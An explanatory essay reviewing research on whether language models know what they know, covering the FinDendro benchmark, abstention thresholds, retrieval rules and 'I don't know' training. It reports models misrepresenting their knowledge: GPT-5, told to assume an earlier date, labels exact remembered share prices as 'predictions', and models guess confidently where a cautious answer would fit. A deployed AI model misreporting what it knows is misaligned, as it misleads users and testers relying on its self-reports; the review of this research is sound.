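Someone testing investment strategies on historical data could ask a model which outcomes it knows and leave those out. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this would work. Its benchmark, FinDendro, has 2,226 dated American facts from 1999 to 2026: 1,353 monthly economic figures, 540 month-end share prices and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. The paper scores every answer against the figure as first published.

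Each fact appears in four separate prompts. For inflation in June 2023, they work like this:

- The value prompt asks what inflation was and offers 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%.
- The recall prompt offers each of those values twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" and a best guess, which makes eight options.
- The prediction prompt asks the model to predict the figure. It has the same eight options, with wording about already knowing the outcome or not.
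- The dated prompt repeats the prediction prompt, but tells the model to assume that today is 31 May 2023.

The researchers took precautions against easy points. For 47% of the numerical facts, a model could find the right option by repeating the previous month's value, so they didn't count those facts as evidence of knowledge. The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months, so they averaged accuracy over rises, cuts and no change, giving each the same weight. This left 1,340 controlled facts, 1,007 with four options and 333 with three. The score expected from guessing is therefore

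(1,007 × 1/4 + 333 × 1/3) / 1,340 ≈ 0.27

Accuracy in the table comes from the value prompt, and the claims come from the recall prompt:

| Model | Right on controlled facts | Claimed to know | Right when it claimed to know | Right when it claimed not to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
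| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5 got 76% of the controlled facts right but claimed to know only about 45% of them, a gap of about 31 percentage points. The 45% is an estimate based on the researchers' breakdown by period, because the 38% they report covers all 2,226 facts.

GPT-5's claims to know a fact help predict whether it is right. It was right 95% of the time when it claimed to know, partly because it made fewer such claims about recent periods, where it has less knowledge. Among facts from the same period, it was still 18 percentage points more accurate when it claimed to know than when it didn't.

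GPT-5's denials are much less useful for finding gaps. In the years before its measured cutoff, it denied knowing 46% of the controlled facts but still answered 75% of those correctly. After the cutoff, it denied knowing all of them and answered 33% correctly. A tester who kept only the facts GPT-5 denied knowing would have kept many outcomes it could already identify.

The Qwen models had the opposite fault. They claimed to know about 70% of the facts, although their accuracy was only about 10 points better than guessing. When GPT-5 said it knew a value, it was right 95% of the time, compared with about 40% for the small models.

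### When do the claims stop?

Qian and colleagues also compare the date when a model's knowledge ends with the date when it stops claiming to know. They find the end of its knowledge by comparing recent accuracy with the model's own accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020, which they call B. The threshold is halfway between B and the chance level, C:

T = C + ½(B − C)

The cutoff is the last quarter in which average accuracy over two quarters stays above T. Suppose a model scored 0.87 on facts from 2015 to 2020. Its threshold is 0.27 + ½(0.87 − 0.27), or 0.57. Here are some invented results for later quarters:

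| Quarter | Accuracy | Average with the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q4 | 0.84 | |
| 2024 Q1 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 2024 Q2 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 2024 Q3 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2024 Q4 | 0.34 | 0.42 |

By this rule, the model's knowledge ends in the third quarter of 2024, even though its accuracy for that quarter alone is below the threshold. Averaging reduces random variation but can set the cutoff slightly too late. A simpler rule sets the end of the model's claims to knowledge at the last quarter for which they are at least half as frequent as for 2015 to 2020.

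The real results were:

| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Self-reported cutoff | Stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2024 Q3 | 2024 Q3 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2024 Q3 | 2024 Q4 | July 2024 | None |
| GPT-4o | 2023 Q1 | 2023 Q2 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2021 Q2 | 2023 Q1 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

All four dates for GPT-5 nearly match. Llama's claims of knowledge continued for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to about chance. The halfway threshold is arbitrary, and the choice matters most for GPT-4o. Setting the threshold a third of the way up from chance changed the gap between GPT-4o's knowledge and its claims from one quarter to six.

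Llama's early date seems odd because external tests put the cutoff of its close relative, Llama 3.1 70B, in late 2023. The likely reason is that those tests covered news events and the direction of the market, while FinDendro mostly tests exact monthly values. A model can learn that inflation was falling without learning the figure. A knowledge map therefore needs to record how precise the questions behind each cutoff were.

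### Does telling a model the date make it forget?

Testers sometimes tell a model to answer as though it were a past date, hoping to keep later events from influencing its answers. With this instruction, the share of GPT-5's answers that included a claim to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%.

When told that it was 31 December 2020 and asked for Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, GPT-5 denied knowing the outcome and "predicted" 55.51 dollars, the exact closing price. For dates before its measured cutoff, GPT-5 labelled 99% of its answers as predictions, and 82% of these were right. For dates after the cutoff, its accuracy was 39%. Anyone who believed the labels would have greatly overestimated its forecasting skill.

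Claims also fell to almost nothing for GPT-4o and Llama, again with little change in accuracy, but rose from 37% to 46% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers tried models trained only on text from before a fixed year, which would avoid the problem altogether, but these models were so small that they scored near chance even on facts from before their cutoffs.

The study by van Adrichem and colleagues may help explain why the instruction has so little effect on recall. Besides the test based on verb tense, they asked models directly for the current year, in ten wordings. Before fine-tuning, OLMo 2 models gave widely scattered years. After fine-tuning on example instructions and replies, they answered 2023 to every wording, which was the most common year in those examples. The models therefore seem to have learned which year to state from the fine-tuning examples, whereas the year implied by verb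 tense comes from pretraining.

The researchers then tried to change both the year a model states and the year its verb tenses imply. A system prompt moved the stated year to the target in 94.6% of 351 cases, but moved the implied year in only 1.7%. Fine-tuning on examples with shifted dates moved the implied year to its target in one of eight models. Editing the parameters could change either year, but an edit designed for one didn't carry over to the other.

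These results suggest why a self-reported cutoff is weak evidence, although stating the current year is a different task from stating a knowledge cutoff, and the detailed experiments used small open models. The date could come from a few fine-tuning examples or from the prompt, and so may not reflect what the model remembers. In FinDendro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B both gave the exact cutoffs their developers state, which were months or years later than their measured cutoffs. At least some Llama models are given December 2023 as their cutoff in the hidden text before a conversation, so they could be repeating it.

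### How much does multiple choice inflate the scores?

Picking a value from a list is easier than producing it, so GPT-5 may know less than 76% suggests. Lucky guesses account for part of the score. If a model knows a share k of the facts and guesses the rest at the chance level, then

0.76 = k + (1 − k) × 0.27

which gives k ≈ 0.67. That is still far above the share it claimed to know.

Partial knowledge is harder to correct for. FinDendro's wrong options are roughly one typical monthly change apart, so a model that remembers only that Intel was trading in the mid-fifties might be able to pick the correct price, 55.51. If the model then said it didn't know the price, it would be right, but the benchmark would still count that answer as a failure of self-knowledge.

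The results for the three types of fact fit this explanation. GPT-5 got 59% of share prices right but claimed to know only 5%. Few people would claim to know the exact closing price of a share from years ago either. For Federal Reserve decisions, which have only three possible outcomes, the four larger models' claims were much closer to their accuracy.

A model can beat chance on multiple-choice questions without knowing the answers. In Ye and colleagues' study, all three OLMo 2 models had failed every unseen question in open-ended form, yet they chose the right option 33% to 44% of the time, when random guessing would give 25%. The wording of the options may have made the right one easier to guess than it would be in a list of similar numbers. GPT-5 scored 33% on FinDendro facts from after its cutoff, which suggests a smaller advantage there, perhaps from extending trends.

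These objections matter more for a knowledge map than for historical tests of investment strategies, where even a rough memory of a share price gives a model an unfair advantage. An ordinary user asks for the price without offering four choices, and GPT-5 might then decline to answer or give a figure that is close but wrong. Qian and colleagues accept that models may behave differently when they answer freely. Repeating the value prompt without options would show how much of the gap remains.

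### Do the methods find the same gaps?

If the methods detect the same gaps in a model's knowledge, they should flag mostly the same questions. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing six methods on open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The methods used token probabilities, stated confidence, a probe, self-review, a question about whether the model needed more information, and an added "none of the above" option.

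They first checked whether each method agreed with itself after a change that shouldn't matter, such as a typo, an extra space or a new order for the answer options. For two lists of flagged questions, R₁ and R₂, they measured the overlap as

|R₁ ∩ R₂| / |R₁ ∪ R₂|

With self-review on Mistral 7B, the lists of questions flagged before and after shuffling the options had an overlap of 0.46. If each list had 100 questions, only about 63 would be on both. Adding one simple worked example to the prompt could change the list even more. When asked whether it needed more information, the model then largely stopped flagging questions, probably because it copied the "No" in the example, and the overlap fell to 0.02.

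A standard score for gap detection did not reflect the effect of typos, spaces and reordering in the prompts. The score combines the share of flagged questions that are real gaps with the share of real gaps the method finds. Self-review scored 0.50 both with the original prompts and after these small changes, although it was right about different questions each time.

Some of the instability probably comes from the models, because their answers changed too. When the researchers gave Mistral a worked example, the token-probability method flagged nearly the same questions, but Mistral repeated its earlier answer on only 68% of the questions the method accepted both times. If a model switches from a right answer to a wrong one, a good method should change its verdict.

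Different methods disagreed even more. For Mistral, the "none of the above" method and stated confidence agreed on 54% of questions in a test of academic subjects, but on only 7% in a test of everyday common sense. That 7% is far below the 50% expected from coin tosses, probably because one method accepted most of the questions while the other rejected most of them.

Badly chosen thresholds contribute to this. These methods turn a confidence score into a verdict using a threshold chosen on 1,000 practice questions, and some thresholds were as high as 0.98 or as low as 0.01. When Zhao and colleagues replaced such extreme values with 0.5, a combined measure of overlap for stated confidence after shuffling rose from 0.05 to 0.48, which is still poor.

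The methods weren't reliably more consistent on larger models, and some were less consistent on the 70-billion-parameter model than on a much smaller one. The study used only multiple-choice questions, where option order adds instability, and it didn't cover agreement among repeated samples. The results are a strong argument against treating any one of these methods as a measurement of what a model knows, but they don't show that every method is equally bad.

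### Searching for gaps automatically

All these methods need somebody to supply the questions. The question-generating program of Wang and Lu uses reinforcement learning, which means that it learns from rewards. GLM-4-9B writes a question, a smaller model answers it, and the program calculates the entropy of the answer from the model's token probabilities. The reward is the change in entropy from the previous answer:

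reward = |previous entropy − current entropy|

The program uses these rewards to choose later questions. An answer with an entropy of 40 or less counts as inside the boundary, and one with 170 or more counts as beyond it. Only about 20% of more than 2,000 answers fell between these thresholds. Wang and Lu take this as evidence that entropy marks a clear knowledge boundary.

The sample questions suggest a different explanation. Those inside the boundary are short factual questions, such as which treaty ended the Russo-Persian War. Those beyond it include "Are there limits to human creativity?" and one about the challenges that future telemedicine might face. Such questions have many good answers, each with many possible wordings, so high entropy doesn't show that the model lacks knowledge.

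The size of the numbers also supports this. The study's formula gives the entropy of a choice among the words in a model's vocabulary, which can't be more than about 17 even for a vocabulary of 100,000, so a value of 211 must come from adding up many tokens. A long answer will usually score higher than a short one, regardless of what the model knows.

Low entropy doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Russia and Persia fought several wars that ended in different treaties, so the question about "the" war has no single answer, yet the model's entropy was only 27. The method would also count a misconception as knowledge if the model repeated it confidently.

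Automatic search could still be valuable because it can reach subjects that human question writers overlook. The program reached low-entropy questions within 50 rounds, which random questioning did not, though experts got there faster. To find real gaps, it would need to ask only questions with short answers and check those answers against a source. Entropy could then guide the search, and the checked answers would show whether it had found a gap.

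### What can a map built from these signals claim?

A map of a model's knowledge based on how often its sampled answers agree shows only where the model is confident until someone checks the answers. After checking enough of them, a tester can draw a more useful conclusion, for example that when at least eight of ten samples agree on a pensions question, the answer is right 90% of the time. That result applies only to the model tested and to questions asked in a similar way. It doesn't show that the model lacks the relevant facts when fewer samples agree.

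Averages over many questions are also safer to report than verdicts on individual ones. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the self-review method's overall score stayed the same while the questions it flagged changed, so a change in punctuation could alter a list of facts that a model "doesn't know". For important questions, a tester could repeat the check with different wordings and record how often the verdict changes.

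How much to rely on a model's denial of knowledge depends on the purpose. If GPT-5 responds that it doesn't know a share price it could have picked from a list, a user who looks up the price loses little. But the same response is nearly useless to a researcher who needs outcomes absent from the model's training data. That researcher should use cutoffs measured from the model's right and wrong answers instead of self-reported cutoffs.

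None of these studies tested a frontier model from 2026. Newer models may be better at recognising gaps in their knowledge, but these studies give no reason to assume so.

Any of these signals can help a tester choose which answers to check first. The tester should also check a random sample of the answers the model gives with full confidence, because those answers are likely to include well-learned misconceptions and outdated facts.

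## How does a map lead to a warning, a search or a refusal?

Suppose a system estimates that a model's answer has a 70% chance of being right. That may be good enough for a pub quiz but not for a question about medicine. The system needs a rule for when to answer that reflects how much harm a mistake would do.

### When is an answer worth giving?

Kalai and colleagues propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence threshold. If the chance of being right is p, an answer scores on average

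p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Since 1 − t is positive, the score is above zero only when p is greater than t.

With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). An answer with a 0.6 chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the system should abstain. If the chance is 0.9, the average rises to 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, and the system should answer.

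A developer can also calculate the threshold from the harm a mistake would do. If a mistake does L times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is L/(1 + L). This is 0.5 when the harm and the good are equal, and 0.9 when the harm is nine times as great. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than inventing a weight limit for a lift. A single product may therefore need several thresholds.

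The rule compares only answering and abstaining, but many systems can also search. Suppose a search would raise the chance of a right answer to 0.95, which gives an expected score of 0.8 points at a threshold of 0.75. For the question with a 0.6 chance, the model would otherwise abstain and score nothing, so searching gains 0.8 points. For the question with a 0.9 chance, searching gains only 0.2 points over answering directly. That may still justify a few seconds' delay, so searching can be worthwhile even when the model's own answer passes the threshold.

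### What if the system has only the map?

When a system has no signal for the individual question, perhaps because the model is closed and repeated sampling would cost too much, it can use the model's measured accuracy in the question's domain as its estimate of p.

For example, in the 2026 paper, Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of the obscure questions in SimpleQA correctly, and its published scores imply that it got 28% wrong. A system with only this information should let the model answer such questions at a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.75, answering them all would score 0.71 − 3 × 0.28, or −0.13 per question, which is worse than never answering.

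Small samples need a correction. If a tester has asked four questions on a topic and the model got all four right, 100% is clearly too high an estimate. A simple remedy is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one:

estimate = (right + 1) / (asked + 2)

This gives 5/6, or 83%, for the four questions. For 140 right answers out of 200, it gives 70%, so the correction makes little difference when the sample is large.

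If the system has a signal for the individual question, it can use that signal to adjust the map's estimate. Suppose a model answers 70% of pensions questions correctly, and at least eight of ten sampled answers agree on 80% of the questions it gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong. Agreement that strong multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and weaker agreement divides them by 4.

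| Domain | Estimate from the map | After strong agreement | After weak agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions | 70% | 90% | 37% |
| History of small towns | 30% | 63% | 10% |

At a threshold of 0.75, strong agreement is enough for a pensions question but not for one about a small town. The example assumes that agreement is equally informative in both domains, which a tester would have to check. In a domain full of popular misconceptions, wrong answers would agree much more often.

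### Does right-or-wrong grading make models guess?

Most benchmarks give zero for both a blank and a wrong answer, so a model can raise its score by guessing. When Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its rubric "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair response that contains hallucinations.

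The 2026 paper includes an experiment on how this could discourage developers from reducing errors. Four models answered each SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether their two responses were consistent. If not, the system abstained. The shares of wrong answers here come from subtracting the published net scores from the shares of right ones:

| Model | Right | Right with the check | Wrong | Wrong with the check |
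|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three models and a third for Claude, but it would have lowered every model's score on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. Kalai and colleagues then added the scoring rule to each question, an approach they call an open rubric. With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty they tried, and even with no penalty, when the system picked the better of the two responses instead of abstaining. They recommend adding such rules to existing benchmarks because developers pay less attention to separate hallucination tests.

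The experiment is good evidence that accuracy scores can make a useful safeguard look bad. It's weaker evidence that grading is the main reason models guess, because it doesn't compare models trained under different grading. Training experiments partly fill this gap. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of the reward for "I don't know" controls the trade-off between accuracy and errors. Outsiders have a harder time testing whether leaderboards determine how companies set such rewards. Companies may also want their models to guess because some users prefer a product that always answers.

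Models sometimes abstain instead of guessing when they have the option. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o was given no confidence threshold for answering, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. A developer who wants a threshold of 50% or 95% would have to change that behaviour.

Stating a threshold in the prompt may not be enough to make a model follow it. The four models in the table abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but without the consistency check they all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than if they had abstained every time. The models in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) kept answering as the penalty grew, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer.

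Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the threshold from the effect of offering a way to abstain. He tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should increase abstention.

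Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain this. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that an answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models scored 0.04. Larger models probably do better, since the four frontier models at least moved in the right direction. But a tester who saw only the jump to 91% could easily have concluded that the small models were following the threshold.

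Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary users rarely state a threshold, which limits their proposal. A model could learn to follow the rule in tests and still guess in conversation.

### Rules outside the model

A developer can put the rule in the software around the model, so that it doesn't depend on the model interpreting it correctly. The software might look up a question's subject in the map, compare the estimate with a threshold and start a search if needed. The developer can inspect the rule and change it the same day, without retraining the model.

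Alex Mallen and colleagues built an early version in 2023. Their dataset, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions about people, places and creative works, and records how often people viewed each subject's Wikipedia page. For each type of question, such as who directed a film, they chose a popularity threshold and fetched documents only for subjects below it. This roughly halved the cost of using GPT-3. It was also more accurate than fetching documents every time, because the documents sometimes led the model to give wrong answers about famous subjects when it would have answered correctly without them.

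Those thresholds are now out of date, since current models know far more about obscure subjects. Popularity also doesn't indicate whether an answer has changed, a weakness of the method that better models don't remove. Many people look up the British prime minister, for example, but a model that finished training before the last change of leader will give the wrong name.

A rule based on dates covers that case. The system searches if the answer could have changed since the model's effective cutoff for the subject. The rule has to use the question's subject as well as its wording, because someone who asks what a bus pass costs probably won't add "currently" or "in 2026".

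Developers often put simpler versions of these rules in the system prompt and leave the model to apply them. The 2025 prompts that Anthropic published for Claude 4 in its apps gave a date for the end of the model's reliable knowledge and told it to answer like a well-informed person from that time talking to someone in the present. A 2024 prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet also told Claude to end its answer with a reminder that it might hallucinate if the topic was so obscure that the internet probably mentioned it only once or twice. The singleton-rate bound on errors is based on facts that rare, so the rule covered the right cases, but Claude had to guess how rare a fact was.

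Claude 4's search instructions, which leaked in 2025, sorted questions by how quickly their answers change, much like the FreshQA classes. Claude was to answer timeless questions from memory, answer and offer to search if the answer changes about once a year, and search immediately if it changes daily or monthly.

These rules work only if their dates are accurate. OpenAI's standard prompt for its GPT-OSS models gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, but *LLMLagBench* found that the larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave much worse answers about events after September 2023. A search rule based on the date in the prompt would therefore let the model answer from memory when asked about events in the nine months between those dates, which it often gets wrong.

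A threshold outside the model also needs calibration for each domain. Moon had models judge whether their own answers were correct, used questions with known answers to convert those judgements into probabilities, and applied the threshold himself. When he calibrated the probabilities on the test questions, this clearly beat letting the models decide at a threshold of 0.5. But when he calibrated on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, and applied the result to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, it did worse than giving the models the option to answer "I abstain". A map that records accuracy for each domain could prevent some of these errors.

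### Training a model on its own map

Instead of consulting a map for each question, a developer can use it to create training examples. In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta described doing this in six steps:

1. Take a passage from the pretraining data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
3. Sample several answers from Llama 3 without the passage.
4. Have Llama 3 compare those answers with the passage and mark them right or wrong.
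5. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is informative.
6. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal for the model to learn instead.

Meta aimed to teach the model to recognise what it already knew rather than to add facts. The method doesn't need people to write questions or mark answers. It trains the model to refuse a question only when its answers are consistently wrong, so that one unlucky sample doesn't teach it to refuse.

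The method checks the model's answers against its training text, so it can't find knowledge that is outdated or was wrong in that text. If the passage gives last year's bus fare, the model passes by repeating it. To partly address this, Meta collected a small set of human-labelled examples on sensitive topics where false or contradictory claims are common.

In R-Tuning, which Hanning Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model answers existing questions with known answers. The developer then adds "I am sure" to the training example for each question it got right and "I am unsure" for each one it got wrong. A common variant replaces the answer to each missed question with "I don't know". With only one attempt per question, a lucky guess counts as knowledge, and a right answer in an unexpected format can be marked wrong.

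An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, try to remove such borderline questions before training. They first train a probe on 10,000 trivia questions to separate those the model got right from those it got wrong. The probe draws a flat boundary through the space of the model's activations. For a new question with activations x, the distance from that boundary is

distance = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖

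where w and b are the numbers the probe has learned. Questions close to the boundary are the uncertain ones, and the probe does little better than chance on the closest of them. The researchers keep only the farthest 25%. They train the model to give the correct answer to those on the known side and "I don't know" to those on the unknown side.

On trivia questions, this raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 75.0 with R-Tuning to 77.6. The score combines how well the model answers questions it could answer before training with how well it declines the others. Training on the closest 25% gave 73.2, which supports the idea that borderline questions make poor examples. A much simpler filter, which kept only questions the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none, scored 76.2. A developer without a probe could therefore get nearly half of the improvement.

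When An and colleagues raised the share of training questions with real answers, the trained model gave more right answers and more wrong ones. They conclude that this kind of training can't eliminate both wrong answers and unnecessary refusals.

### Can one model learn several thresholds?

Fine-tuning on fixed examples usually teaches one level of caution. A more flexible approach puts the threshold in the prompt and uses reinforcement learning with the rewards and penalties from the start of this section. An earlier attempt failed because the model behaved almost identically at every threshold.

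He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace the failure mainly to how a common training method, GRPO, processes rewards. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each one and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a group contains two right answers and two wrong ones:

| Threshold | Rewards | Average | Standard deviation | After subtracting and dividing |
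|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1, 1, −3, −3 | −1 | 2 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 0.9 | 1, 1, −9, −9 | −4 | 5 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

The model gets the same feedback in both cases, although mistakes should count for much more at 0.9. Dividing by the standard deviation causes this whenever a group contains only two kinds of outcome, and groups with all three were rare.

Without the division, the wrong answers get −2 at the lower threshold and −5 at the higher one. The penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1, so a few questions with very high thresholds could dominate training. He and colleagues therefore multiply all the rewards for a question by (1 − t)ᵇ and raise b gradually from 0 to 1. This shrinks the largest penalties without changing when answering has a higher expected reward than refusing.

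As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the 4-billion-parameter model's average abstention rate over eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from about 68% to 81%. This improves on earlier attempts, but a model following a threshold of 0.9 should be right at least 90% of the time when it answers, so a developer would still have to measure what each threshold achieves in practice.

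### Why do the labels go stale?

A "don't know" label describes one version of one model. If the developer trains that model on more text, it may learn some of the facts labeled "don't know", and the old examples would then teach it to withhold them. It may also forget facts that the examples still mark as known. The models in *LMEnt* both learned and forgot facts during pretraining.

Using labels from another model causes the same problem. A small model trained on a large model's "known" questions would learn to answer many that it can only guess at. Developers should label questions using the exact version they are about to train, and repeat the process after each major update. Reinforcement learning reduces the problem during training because it bases rewards on the model's current answers, but it can't update a model after release.

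Labels can also become outdated when facts change, even if the model stays the same. Training may have taught a model to state a tax rate confidently because the rate was right at the time. If parliament later changes the rate, the model's confidence makes its error more convincing. This is a good reason to use a search rule for facts that change often.

### Which response fits which gap?

A system has more options than a full answer or "I don't know". The best response depends on what is missing and who can supply it.

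| Response | When it helps | Good wording | Poor wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated answer | The fact was right at a known time and changes slowly | "Tesla offered five car models in late 2024. It may have added or dropped some since." | "My information may be out of date." |
| Specific caveat | One part of the answer is doubtful | "The bridge is a steel arch. I'm unsure of the opening year, which may be 1921." | "Please verify all important information." |
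| Less specific answer | The general fact is solid but the detail isn't | "Allan Peiper was born in Australia, but I don't know the town." | "Allan Peiper was born in his hometown." |
| Clarifying question | The user has the missing detail | "How long have you worked there? Statutory redundancy pay requires two years' service." | "Can you tell me more?" |
| Search | A current or obscure fact has a source | "The operator's website lists the monthly pass at €62 from 1 March." | "I checked online and this is correct." |
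| Abstention | No available evidence settles the matter | "I found no record of why the bakery closed. The district archive may have trade registers from 1931." | "I can't help with that." |

The good wordings identify the doubtful part, and most give the user something to check or do. A general disclaimer does neither, and it appears with both right and wrong answers, so users have little reason to keep reading it. "I can't help with that" is especially poor because it sounds like a policy refusal rather than an admission that the system doesn't know.

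Exact probabilities can help someone compare risks, but they often sound odd. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model output that gives somebody's birthday with 1/365 certainty. In that case, "I don't know" is clearer.

### Less specific answers

People often give a less specific but safe answer when they are unsure of the details. Someone who isn't sure which Australian state the cyclist Allan Peiper comes from can still call him Australian. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) name this behavior after the philosopher Paul Grice, who described how cooperative speakers try to be informative without claiming more than they know.

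The researchers tested whether language models do this. In facts about real people, companies and products, they replaced the names with invented ones that were almost entirely absent from the models' training data. Probes could distinguish real names from invented ones well in models with more than 2 billion parameters. Other probes could predict whether a model was about to give a specific or a general completion. But the models mostly gave specific completions for invented names too, and the larger models assigned a higher probability to a wrong specific answer than to a correct general one.

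The models were from the Pythia family, which dates from 2023, and were not trained as assistants. They continue text as their training data would, and a biography rarely states that someone was born in "a region in his country". The result therefore doesn't show how a current chatbot would behave, but it suggests that a developer would have to train a model to use its signal of unfamiliarity in this way, as Google apparently did when it connected a similar signal to refusals in Gemma.

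Some general answers are also too vague to be useful. The researchers' correct alternatives included "his hometown", which is true of almost anyone's birthplace. A less specific answer helps only if it rules something out, as "Australia" does.

### Asking the user

A search can make an answer worse if the missing fact is about the user. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) describes a system that is asked, "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?" The system finds the correct law and replies that employees are entitled after two years' service, but the user has worked for their employer for only 14 months. Every sentence in the reply matches the source, but the user may still be misled.

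The framework sorts the information a question requires into known and missing. If nothing is missing, the system answers. If the user could supply the missing information, the system asks for it, and otherwise it abstains. For a question about redundancy pay, the system would ask how long the user has worked for the employer.

Baidya trained a model with 7 billion parameters to choose among these three actions. It scored 56%, with each action weighted equally, while the best of three retrieval systems without this training scored 35%. Three systems are too few to establish his conclusion that developers can't achieve this without training. Even the trained model chose badly often enough that, for common questions, a simple rule might be safer, such as always asking about length of service before discussing redundancy pay.

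Each clarifying question delays the user, so if there are only two or three possibilities, it's often better to answer for all of them: "Yes, if you have two years' service. With less, you generally have no statutory right."

### What do developers ask of their models?

In its constitution for Claude, a document published in January 2026 on how the model should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to express calibrated uncertainty, admitting a lack of knowledge when it's relevant and conveying no more or less confidence than it has. Anthropic also treats unnecessary warnings and caveats as a failure to help, so adding a disclaimer to every answer would not meet Anthropic's standard.

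OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Its 2025 editions rank outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI wants a model to express uncertainty when that uncertainty should affect what the user does, and to be more explicit about it when a mistake could have serious consequences. If the model has no leading guess, it should admit that it doesn't know.

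Neither document gives a numerical threshold. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, call the company's ranking vague. It puts a right answer ahead of no answer and no answer ahead of a wrong one. Any penalty for wrong answers produces that order, so the ranking is compatible with a threshold of 0.1 or 0.99. A general document can reasonably leave this open, since a threshold that suits a trivia game would be dangerously low in a hospital. But each company that builds a product must then choose its own threshold, and users usually can't find out what it is.

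### From the map to a reply on breast screening

In April 2024, the US Preventive Services Task Force lowered the age at which it recommends starting regular mammograms from 50 to 40. Since 2016, it had recommended one every two years from 50 to 74 and left the decision to individual women in their forties.

Suppose a woman asks a health assistant in late 2025, "I'm 42 and live in Ohio. Do I need a mammogram yet?" The assistant runs on GPT-OSS-120B and can search. Its developer has set the threshold at 0.9 because a wrong answer could lead someone to miss a screening.

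The training data has excellent coverage of the subject, but much of it is about the older advice. The change came between this model's two cutoff dates. The data should include it if the cutoff is June 2024, as the standard prompt states, but may not if the cutoff is September 2023, the effective cutoff for news. The data could also include the Task Force's May 2023 draft of the new recommendation, so the model might give either age with equal confidence.

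Suppose that in the developer's tests, the model correctly answers 85% of questions about screening advice that hasn't changed since September 2023, and 40% where it has. Neither figure reaches 90%, so the assistant shouldn't answer from memory. The question contains no word such as "latest" to trigger a search, but the map marks screening advice as a subject that changes, so the assistant looks up the Task Force's recommendation.

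The woman has given her age and country, but the assistant doesn't know whether she has symptoms or a high risk of breast cancer. It can cover those cases in a sentence without delaying its answer. It might reply: "Yes, if you're at average risk. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends a mammogram every two years from 40 to 74. You may have heard 50, which was its advice until April 2024. If you have a lump, a BRCA gene mutation or a history of breast cancer, you should speak to your doctor, because this schedule isn't meant for you."

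The search could also find that the American Cancer Society considers screening optional from 40 to 44 and recommends it every year from 45. Both organisations support letting a 42-year-old have a mammogram, so "experts disagree" would be a poor summary. The assistant could instead explain that the American Cancer Society treats screening at her age as a choice.

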